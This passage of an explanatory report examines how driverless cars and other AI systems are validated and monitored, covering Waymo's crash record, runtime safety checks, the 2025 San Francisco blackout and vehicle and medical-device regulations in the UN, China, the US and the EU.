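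The good record on injuries does not show that the cars reduce deaths either. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, warn that the causes of minor crashes may differ from those of severe ones. Waymo also cites its simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations suggest that the cars would prevent many of the fatal crashes that people cause, but they can't reveal new kinds of crash that the cars themselves might cause.

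### Disputes about what the record means

Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls Kalra and Paddock's paper dated and lists five reasons why a good crash record may not show that a car is acceptably safe. Ladkin replies that neither the questions nor the calculations have dated. Both can be right, because two of Koopman's reasons, software updates and changing surroundings, concern whether past miles still count as evidence, and discarding those miles would only lengthen the wait that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The other three concern the human benchmark and aspects of safety that an overall failure rate doesn't measure.

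Koopman argues that every software update could invalidate earlier experience, and updates may come as often as weekly. Waymo replies that researchers often pool data from different versions of a safety technology, and that recent miles make up more of its total because the fleet has grown. It also checks each new release before using it. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's past safety, but passengers need to know how safe the current release is.

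A bad update takes longer to detect when the harm it causes is rarer. Suppose a release doubled the injury-crash rate. Over ten million miles, which Waymo drives in a few weeks, the expected number of injury crashes would rise from about 7 to 13. An alarm set at 12 crashes would catch the change about two times in three, with about a 4% chance of a false alarm. For serious injuries, the same test would need about 600 million miles. Monitoring can therefore catch a general deterioration fairly quickly, but an increase in only the worst crashes could go unnoticed through many updates.

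Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers five of its 15 metropolitan areas. Across those five, Waymo's injury-crash rate varied only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate varied from 1.95 to 6.71. This is a good reason to expect similar results in another city with similar streets and weather. But none of the five gets much snow, so the comparison provides no evidence about driving in snow.

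The average human driver may be too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people driving old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) argues that Waymo should compare its cars with newer vehicles that have better driver-assistance systems. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re made a similar comparison, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021.

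Insurance claims depend partly on who was at fault, and Koopman warns that companies can choose a measure that makes them look good. But Waymo's main comparison includes all crashes, regardless of fault. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. If their injury-crash rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64% lower than theirs.

Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust its main benchmark for time of day because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages. CleanTechnica reports that Waymo has published two further studies on how time and place affect the comparison with human drivers.

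Driverless taxis often travel empty, so they carry fewer people who could be hurt. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%. So empty cars probably account for little of the difference.

**Harms other than crashes.** An automated taxi that blocks a fire engine may cause great harm without crashing. Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, also mention cars that drive on light-rail tracks, run red lights or pass stopped school buses. They argue that the public expects careful and competent driving, even when bad driving does not cause a crash.

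When Waymo compares its cars' crash record with that of human drivers, it counts only crashes in which its own car is hit or hits something, including those where another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. If a Waymo brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison leaves the crash out. Waymo uses this rule because police records treat human drivers the same way. The rule makes the comparison fair, but it omits a harm that could be more common with automated cars.

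Koopman also imagines a robotaxi that brakes so unexpectedly that other drivers keep rear-ending it. It is never at fault, but its passengers get hurt. Waymo's cars do not fit this description on average. According to Smart Cities Dive, IIHS found that other drivers rear-end them 40% less often than they rear-end human drivers.

Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are "safe enough", and does not claim that fewer crashes make them so. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

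### The RAVE checklist

Many of these disputes are about how to make a fair comparison. The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) gives 15 recommendations for studies that compare automated and human driving. Its contributors came from Waymo, its former competitor Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities. The checklist recommends that researchers match the human and automated data, state the uncertainty, describe the fleet and its operating conditions, and draw only conclusions that the study design supports. If researchers can't remove a bias, it advises them to test how much the bias affects the results or choose the assumption that makes the automated cars look worse.

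Matching the data includes using the same units. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company's own rate counts each of its cars that crashes, so the comparable figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make an automated fleet look about 80% worse than it should.

The checklist makes it easier to find weaknesses in a study, but it can't supply missing data. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so a company with a poor record can prevent outsiders from calculating its crash rate by keeping its mileage private. Waymo employees and the IIHS study's lead author helped write the checklist. The recommendations are sensible on their merits, but an independent study would be more convincing if the researchers could check the mileage themselves.

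### What an average implies about one condition

A fleet's overall failure rate limits how high its failure rate can have been in any particular condition. If the overall rate is R and the fleet drove a share s of its miles in that condition, its failure rate there was at most R/s, because a higher rate would require more failures than the fleet had.

The limit is weak for rare conditions. Waymo's overall rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If work zones made up 0.1% of its miles, the rate there could have been as high as 670, or almost 180 times the human average for all streets. If the fleet has never met a condition, that condition's share of miles, s, is zero and there is no limit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's figures exclude freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. The 82% figure therefore gives no direct evidence about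 Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes, which they kept entering after a repair.

Records of where each crash happened would help. If work zones made up 0.1% of its mileage, Waymo would have driven about 271,000 miles in them. With no injury crashes there, the 3/n formula would give an upper limit of 11 injury crashes per million miles, still about three times the human average for all streets. Lowering the limit to that average would take about 800,000 work-zone miles without an injury crash, or about 800 million miles of driving overall.

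The company could reach 800,000 miles much sooner by sending cars to work zones on purpose. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 mph would take about two weeks. But if they kept driving through the same ten work zones, the miles would not be independent, and the company would learn much less about other work zones than about those ten.

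## Can the system be built so that less must be known in advance?

A company can send its cars to work zones, but not to conditions that nobody has thought of. To handle those, engineers can try to design a system that relies on only a few facts about its surroundings, checks them while it runs, and switches to a safe fallback when one stops being true. They then need to know what the system relies on, which is far less than everything it might encounter.

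### A few assumptions, checked on the road

Seshia and colleagues call this introspective environment modelling. Engineers start from the requirement and look for a set of assumptions about the environment, A, such that the system satisfies the requirement whenever A holds and can check efficiently, while it is running, whether A holds. If a person shares control, they should also be able to understand the assumptions, so that the system can explain why it may fail. A takes the place of E in Jackson's argument, but engineers now have to show that the system will detect in time when A is false, rather than that A is always true.

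Their example is again the car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. They give no figures, so these are invented. Suppose the car follows another, both at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), and must never come closer than two metres. It takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², so it travels 10 metres before braking and 33.3 metres while braking. If the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 25 metres before stopping. The gap must therefore be at least 43.3 − 25 + 2 = 20.3 metres.

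This calculation works whether the driver in front brakes for a deer or a football, so nobody has to list the reasons. It does rely on four assumptions:

| Assumption | How the car can check it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Measure its speed many times a second | It hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once |
| The car's own brakes can deliver 6 m/s² | Estimate the road's grip from wheel slip | The first patch of ice comes during the emergency |
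| The measured gap is correct | Compare the camera with a laser scanner | Both miss the same low trailer |
| Nobody enters the gap | Track cars in the next lanes | A car cuts in faster than expected |

The car can confirm only that the driver in front has not braked too hard so far. By the time a measurement shows that the driver has, it is too late to widen the gap. Monitoring an assumption is therefore useful only if the assumption fails slowly enough, or with enough warning, for the car to respond.

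Engineers could drop the assumed limit on the other car's braking and allow for it to stop dead, but the gap would then have to be 45.3 metres. Seshia and colleagues would ideally use the weakest assumptions that still guarantee the requirement, because these hold in more situations. In city traffic, though, other drivers would tend to move into a 45-metre gap, and the car would have to drop back each time. Monitoring can reduce the need for a long gap. The car needs 37 metres if a slippery road cuts its braking to 4 m/s², but if it can measure grip, it can keep the shorter gap on dry days.

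In 2017, Seshia and colleagues reported that they could extract such assumptions in simple cases, but that the method needed more research to become practical.

### Staying within narrower limits

A company that can't validate its cars in snow can keep them off the road when it snows. A narrower operational design domain (ODD) shortens the list of conditions that engineers have to understand, but the car must then detect when it is about to leave the ODD, often with a learned component that is sometimes wrong. The National Academies explain that to train such a detector, designers have to "surround" the ODD with examples of every way of leaving it, which again requires a list of those ways. Designers also have to choose a threshold that catches nearly every departure without too many false alarms.

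Companies and regulators often narrow an ODD after something has gone wrong, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center tried to derive the limits of the ODD from operating records. They treat each recorded state of an aircraft as an anchor point and count a new state as inside the ODD if it lies close enough to the anchors. They tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an experimental collision-avoidance system, whose true limits they already knew.

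When the method accepted a state, it was right more than 99% of the time. But at the chosen threshold it accepted only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. Many of those test states lay far from anything in the records. The method would refuse states much less often for an aircraft flying as before, because the threshold was set to exclude about 10% of states like the recorded ones.

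Christensen and colleagues also declared one region of the vertical system's ODD off limits. The tightest convex boundary round the records wrongly accepted 54.7% of the states in that region. The method accepted 4.2% without any examples from the region and 0.55% with them, but this last improvement depended on knowing where the forbidden region was. The method's boundary also shows where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that pilots often flew through would count as inside.

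Christensen and colleagues left neural-network detectors out of their comparison because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain.

### A simple controller in reserve

Another approach is to let a learned controller drive as long as a much simpler one could still bring the car to safety. Engineers then verify only the simple controller and the rule for switching to it, and don't have to predict everything the learned controller might do.

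This works only if the simple controller has good information. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a car that parks itself. The car has a simple emergency brake that acts whenever the object detector, which is a neural network, finds an obstacle within a critical distance.

Suppose the planner steers towards a person once in 1,000 trips and the brake fails once in 100 emergencies. If the two failures are independent, the car hits somebody once in 100,000 trips. But if half of the planner's mistakes happen because the detector missed the person, the brake doesn't act in those cases either, and the car hits somebody about once in 2,000 trips. A separate sensor that stops the car for anything solid would remove much of this dependence, but it would also cause more unnecessary stops.

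The simple controller also needs a safe state to put the system in. A parked car is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. If a hospital's early-warning tool shuts itself off when its inputs look strange, a nurse may take the blank screen to mean that every patient on the ward is stable. The tool has to show that it has stopped working, and someone then has to check the patients by hand.

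### Detecting what is new

The National Academies recommend giving every learned component its own novelty detector. Such a detector can miss things that are new only in a respect that never varied in the training data, like the car hanging from a crane.

Testing a novelty detector is awkward because once engineers have collected examples of something new, they usually want to train on them. They can hold some back, for example by leaving every scooter out of the training data and then measuring how often the detector flags scooters. The result indicates how well the detector flags things that differ from the training data in the way scooters do. Applying it to future novelties assumes that they resemble the ones held back, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before release.

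False alarms are a problem even for a good detector, because new things are rare. Suppose a fleet observes a million objects a day, of which 100 are of a new kind. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 95 are real. Cars could reasonably slow down slightly for each alarm. If they stopped and called a person each time, the company would need staff for about 10,000 calls a day, and the detector would still miss five new objects.

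### Stated uncertainty

A detector can also attach a probability to each output. If these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the outputs marked 90% are correct, the rest of the system can act on them. In the National Academies' example, a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, so it slows down and moves closer, and at night it can turn up its headlights. Both actions help the car find out more while reducing the danger.

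A detector can be calibrated on average and still misleading in particular conditions. Suppose it marks 1,000 objects as 90% certain and is right about 900:

| | Objects | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Night | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A taxi that works only at night would treat these outputs as far more reliable than they are. Engineers can recalibrate them with fairly little data, according to the National Academies, but the data must closely match the conditions of use.

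Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose adjusting the stated confidence to conditions the car can measure, such as light in lux or visibility in metres. They link these measurements to the detector's reliability in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. This would correct the night-time figure if someone had listed darkness as a cause.

They also refine the ODD's limits by fitting rules to simulated runs. As printed, one rule puts a car travelling above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. Another, with the other conditions unchanged, puts a car travelling above 56.64 km/h inside it if no more than 1.84 cm of rain falls an hour. The two rules therefore contradict each other for a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry day. A reader can spot this contradiction much more easily in written rules than in a neural network.

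### How long it takes to notice a decline

The mechanisms described so far check one moment at a time. A gradual change in patients or users may leave each case looking normal, so teams also monitor performance over many cases. The team runs a statistical test on a window of recent cases and raises an alarm if accuracy falls below a threshold.

Suppose accuracy was 90% at release and has fallen to 87%. When accuracy is measured on 100 cases, chance alone moves the result by about three percentage points either way, which is as much as the fall. If the alarm threshold is set to give no more than 5% false alarms, a window of 100 cases would reveal the decline only about one time in four.

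For a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of catching the fall, the number of cases needed is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.87 × 0.13)) / 0.03]² ≈ 670

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The team would raise the alarm if 590 or fewer of the 670 cases were correct. Other choices give very different windows. The last column assumes that experts check 100 cases a week:

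| Accuracy falls from 90% to | False alarms per window | Chance of catching it | Cases | Time to fill the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 80% | 69 | 5 days |
| 87% | 5% | 80% | 670 | 7 weeks |
| 87% | 1% | 90% | 1,416 | 14 weeks |
| 88.5% | 5% | 80% | 2,580 | 26 weeks |

Detecting a fall half as large takes nearly four times as many cases. If the fall happens halfway through a window, the earlier cases dilute it, and the alarm may come a whole window later. A team can find a fall sooner by testing overlapping windows every day, but each extra test is another chance of a false alarm, so the team needs a stricter threshold. A team that tests 20 wards separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect one false alarm per round on average even if nothing has changed.

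The calculation also assumes that somebody finds out the right answer for each case. If a hospital needs 30 days to establish whether a patient deteriorated, the seven weeks become eleven. If staff review only the patients the tool flagged, they never see the ones it missed. When a patient is treated, staff sometimes can never learn whether the patient would have deteriorated without treatment. Taxi operators rarely find out whether a taxi should have let a pedestrian go first.

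A team that doesn't know the right answers can monitor the inputs or the number of alerts, and see a large change within hours. But many changes in the inputs are harmless, and the right answer can change while the inputs stay the same. The most dependable solution is to pay experts to judge a random sample of recent cases, although the team's budget limits how small a decline it can detect this way.

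### Asking a person for help

Driverless taxis rely on people to deal with much of what their designers did not foresee. When a car can't decide what to do, it contacts a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). These assistants advise the cars but do not drive them. About half work in the Philippines and half in the United States, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

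Koopman thinks robotaxis aren't currently viable for general use without such help, and lists four conditions for it to be safe:

- **The car must recognise that it needs help.** Koopman considers this far from solved, because learned components tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
- **The assistant must understand the situation.** This may require looking back at earlier events, such as a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile ago.
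- **The assistant must have enough time and control.** Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
- **Assistants' mistakes must be rare enough.** If a car can't tell whether a light is red and the assistant wrongly answers that it is green, the car has no good way to correct the answer.

The connection delay is small by comparison. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car moving at 15 metres a second travels less than four metres in 250 milliseconds.

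The condition about mistakes is in dispute. Seven companies told US Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office (2026) replies that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The claim is also hard to accept in general, because a car that requests help with a traffic light it can't interpret has little basis for rejecting wrong advice about that light, even if it can reject advice to drive into a wall.

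Koopman argues that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions. But the conditions describe one car and one assistant, and the best-known failure of remote assistance involved hundreds of cars at once.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that this precaution dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

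Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

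Some later accounts, including one by the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the figure in the filing is the number of stops, some of which had ordinary causes such as congestion. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, at least three-quarters of them without a two-minute stop.

A rough calculation shows how a system like this can cope for hours and then fail quickly. Its figures are invented, except for the numbers of cars and assistants, and it leaves out the assistants' work in other cities. If each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If all 829 cars are out at once, each drives for three minutes between dark signals, and a car sends a request at one signal in five, about 55 requests arrive each minute and the assistants keep up. If every car sends a request at every signal,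 about 276 arrive each minute at first, and a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then about 410 cars are standing still at any moment, and each stop lasts nearly three minutes.

On an ordinary day, different cars' needs for help are mostly unrelated, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at the same time. The design relied on staff answering promptly, and that assumption failed for the whole fleet at once.

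The city's records show how the stops affected other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. SFMTA warns that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the outage, but it also says staff were too busy to record many incidents.

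The accounts differ in places. Waymo reports no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters found one of its cars blocking traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move, while the city has records of at least four such incidents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that Waymo's staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 more.

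Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", not a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Suspending it earlier would probably have helped, but not immediately. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because the cars were still on the streets. Some also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, notes that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

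Waymo has since introduced an alarm that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The alarm detects drift without needing to know the right answers, and it suits this task because the change is large and abrupt. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In the invented example, the existing staff can handle the requests if cars send them at only one signal in five, while answering a request at every signal would take about twice as many people.

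These repairs suit the emergency that prompted them better than they suit the next one. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Many cars again needed help at once, but a better rule for dark signals could not have prevented this.

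### The cost of stopping when unsure

A stopped car is unlikely to hit anybody, but the outage showed that stopping can harm others, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that a Waymo attorney at an AV safety forum called the usual safety check counterproductive in that situation. She said that a car should sometimes decide for itself to go, even without an answer.

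Whether that is right depends on how likely the car is to be wrong and how much harm the wait does. Suppose a car that goes without confirmation causes a crash once in 100,000 dark signals. On a quiet night, a ten-second wait does little harm and is worth it to avoid that risk. If the wait is three minutes and the car is one of 400 blocking the streets, holding up one ambulance in every 10,000 waits could easily do more harm than the crashes avoided. The best rule for each car therefore depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing, which its own cameras can't show. A person or program has to monitor the whole fleet and change the rule for all the cars. If that person or program wrongly marks a region as blacked out, many cars will become less cautious at the same time.

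Waymo can also take its cars off the road before trouble starts. It tracked a storm in November 2026, reduced its fleet in advance and paused its Bay Area service around 11 a.m. on the 18th, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. The outcome was much milder than in the blackout, but the two emergencies were too different to compare fairly.

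Pausing the service can lead to more injuries as well as lost revenue. If passengers made the same trips with average human drivers instead of in Waymo's cars, every million miles of cancelled service would lead to about three more injury crashes, judging by the injury-crash rates of both. But those rates come mostly from ordinary days, and nobody has comparable figures for floods or blackouts. The increase would also be smaller because some passengers would stay at home. The safety argument is therefore strongest against long or frequent pauses in normal conditions, and weak against pausing for a few hours in a storm.

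## What do standards and regulators accept?

Waymo itself decided to pause its service in the November storm, but governments and standards bodies also influence when such a system may start work, what its maker must check afterwards and who can stop it. None of the main schemes requires a complete specification of the environment or users' needs. Most require the maker to state the conditions the system is meant for, argue that it is safe enough in them, and report what happens in use.

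### ISO 21448 and unknown hazards

Older safety standards for car electronics deal mainly with parts that break. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed, as when a sound camera feeds a detector that never learned to recognise people in yellow jackets. It sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests show that the car stops for people at a crossing | Tests show that the car misses people in yellow jackets |
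| Unknown | The car would cope with a carnival float, but nobody has checked | The car would misjudge a vehicle hanging from a crane, and nobody has thought of it |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups acceptably small. When testers discover the problem with yellow jackets, that scenario moves from the unknown hazardous group to the known one. Engineers can then retrain the detector or keep the car away from places where people wear such jackets. A scenario can also become hazardous again, as waiting behind a school bus did with Waymo's software release of September 2025, so the groups describe one version of a car at one time.

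Nobody can count the scenarios in the unknown hazardous group, so the standard has makers set a target for the remaining risk and gather evidence that they have met it. Suppose a maker will accept one unforeseen hazardous event per million miles. By the 3/n formula, three million miles without such an event would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is no higher than that. This puts an upper limit on the rate for the whole group without listing its scenarios, but only for driving that resembles those three million miles.

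### A safety case and a doubt that defeats it

UL 4600, an American standard drafted under Koopman's leadership, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. The National Academies explain that each safety claim must be supported by evidence and reasoning that a reader can follow from start to finish. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, stresses that the case must also include an argument for why the evidence as a whole is sufficient.

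A very short case for a driverless taxi might look like this, with invented figures:

- **Claim:** The taxi is acceptably safe around pedestrians on city streets at night.
- **Argument:** At its top speed at night, the taxi can stop within 30 metres, so it is safe if it detects people at 40 metres.
- **Evidence:** The detector found 9,990 of 10,000 people at 40 metres in night-time recordings, and the car stopped in time in all 200 track tests.

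A reviewer learns that all the recordings came from streets with working lamps. Some city streets have none, so the test results, though still correct, no longer support the claim. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater.

The maker can test on unlit streets or narrow the claim to lit ones. If it narrows the claim, the car must be able to tell when the streetlights are out, because a power cut like San Francisco's could darken a street while taxis are driving on it.

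A written argument helps here because reviewers can see which step to question. But they can raise only the doubts they think of. The National Academies suggest having several teams develop requirements independently and treating good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid.

The overlap can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 80 hazards and another lists 60, with 40 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are about 120. The two lists contain 100 between them, so about 20 are missing. But engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which would make the lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

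### Describing the operational design domain

A safety case applies only within the stated operational design domain (ODD). The 2023 standard ISO 34503 gives makers a common vocabulary for describing an ODD, with headings for scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects such as other vehicles.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) puts this vocabulary into a form that software can check. Its example describes Swedish roads with right-hand traffic, clear markings and lanes 2.8 metres wide. The template accepts only widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres, so the software would reject a typing error such as 28. The format should also let test tools check whether a scene lies inside the domain.

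Their description is restrictive, meaning that it includes only what somebody has listed, whereas a permissive description includes everything that nobody has excluded. Under a permissive description, the maker's safety claim would cover a new kind of vehicle, as the electric scooter once was, as soon as it appeared on the street, even though nobody had tested for it. A restrictive description leaves the new vehicle out until somebody adds it.

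ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) doesn't define basic test procedures or monitoring requirements for the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), which leaves both to the maker. A maker can write "no fog" in an ODD without saying how the car will recognise fog.

An ODD also has no entry for how people behave in traffic. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, pointed this out in a proposal to correct the UN's draft guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the proposal in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). An ODD could therefore list Pittsburgh's roads, weather and vehicles and still omit the custom of letting a left-turning driver go first.

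### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One is a global technical regulation, which countries including the United States and China may build into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

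Both texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use, as a Japanese official explained at a session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, the maker must describe the ODD, including roads, weather, lighting and other road users. It must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulator is credible. After release, it must investigate and report safety problems. Authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

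The draft requires driving "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" but sets no numerical threshold for performance. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this requirement and ranks no approach above the others. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

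The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, supported adopting the global text but objected that nobody can currently measure this standard. It also found no clear point at which a maker has done enough validation. The complaint is fair because makers might choose different comparisons, and a car could pass one and fail another. One maker might compare its crash rate with that of average drivers, while another might compare its braking with a model of an attentive driver.

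A numerical threshold would create a different problem. If the regulation required makers to prove a lower death rate than human drivers have, no maker could drive far enough to do so before its first approval, as Kalra and Paddock found. A threshold for something easier to measure, such as braking distance, would leave out most of what careful driving involves.

### China and the United States

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which must not rely on a person within their operational design domain. If the person doesn't take over from a Level 3 system, the car must perform a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. China published the standard on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

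The Chinese standard builds on the UN approach and adds standardised test scenarios, according to 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will also strengthen requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse.

Standard scenarios let a regulator compare two cars on the same task, which separate safety cases don't. But manufacturers can tune their cars to a published list of scenarios, and Li and colleagues found that a system that passes a scenario may still fail easier versions of it.

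The United States has no equivalent federal regulation for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the law requires those standards to be objective so that a manufacturer can tell whether it complies. A safety case fits poorly here because somebody has to judge whether its argument is good enough. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may decline to adopt the global text if it gives its reasons in writing. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its own rules.

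NHTSA relies more on what happens after release. Smith and Wansley note in *Regulating Robotaxis* that it finds investigations and recalls easier to use than rulemaking. They also describe a 2022 UN resolution that called for taking scientific evidence into account when introducing new traffic technology. American and European delegates both accepted this wording, but the Americans took it to mean that rules should follow real-world data, while the Europeans thought it meant that rules should come first.

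Regulating these systems after deployment depends on good reports. In 2026 NHTSA applied to renew its crash-reporting requirement for automated vehicles in a streamlined form. It may also ask for more in other areas. A paper it submitted to the UN working group in October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists possible chapters on safety cases and on three areas where Waymo's cars had caused trouble: remote assistance, emergency responders and work zones.

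### Change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, so it has to decide what to do when a maker later retrains a model. Hospitals might wait months for an improvement if the FDA reviewed every version, but without any further review, its first decision would soon apply to a model that nobody uses.

In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, a plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the authorised plan can release those changes without a new submission.

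For example, the maker of an eye-screening model might plan to support new cameras. Its protocol could require the retrained model to detect at least 180 of 200 diseased eyes photographed with the new camera. This test would address the problem D'Amour and colleagues found with unfamiliar cameras.

The test plan should limit the number of attempts. A model that really detects 86% of diseased eyes has about a 6% chance of passing this test. But if the maker trains ten such models, tests each on a fresh set of 200 eyes and releases the first to pass, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%.

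A plan covers only changes that the maker foresaw and that keep the device within its intended use. Diagnosing a different disease would need a new submission. A plan may allow retraining on data from recent patients, which could help when something like COVID-19 changes what a fever is likely to indicate. But a plan can't make the retraining data reliable if treatment has hidden which warnings were right.

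Changes among patients can also go unnoticed when nobody has altered the device. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a device that fails to give a warning doesn't appear faulty. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect a decline, but this created no new duty.

### The EU AI Act and general-purpose assistants

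The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to many industries, though it leaves driverless cars mostly to vehicle law. The provider of a high-risk system must state its "intended purpose", which includes the context and conditions of use. The provider must also manage the risks of that use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and collect data on how the system performs after sale. A major change requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented it in the first assessment. This exception works much like an FDA change plan.

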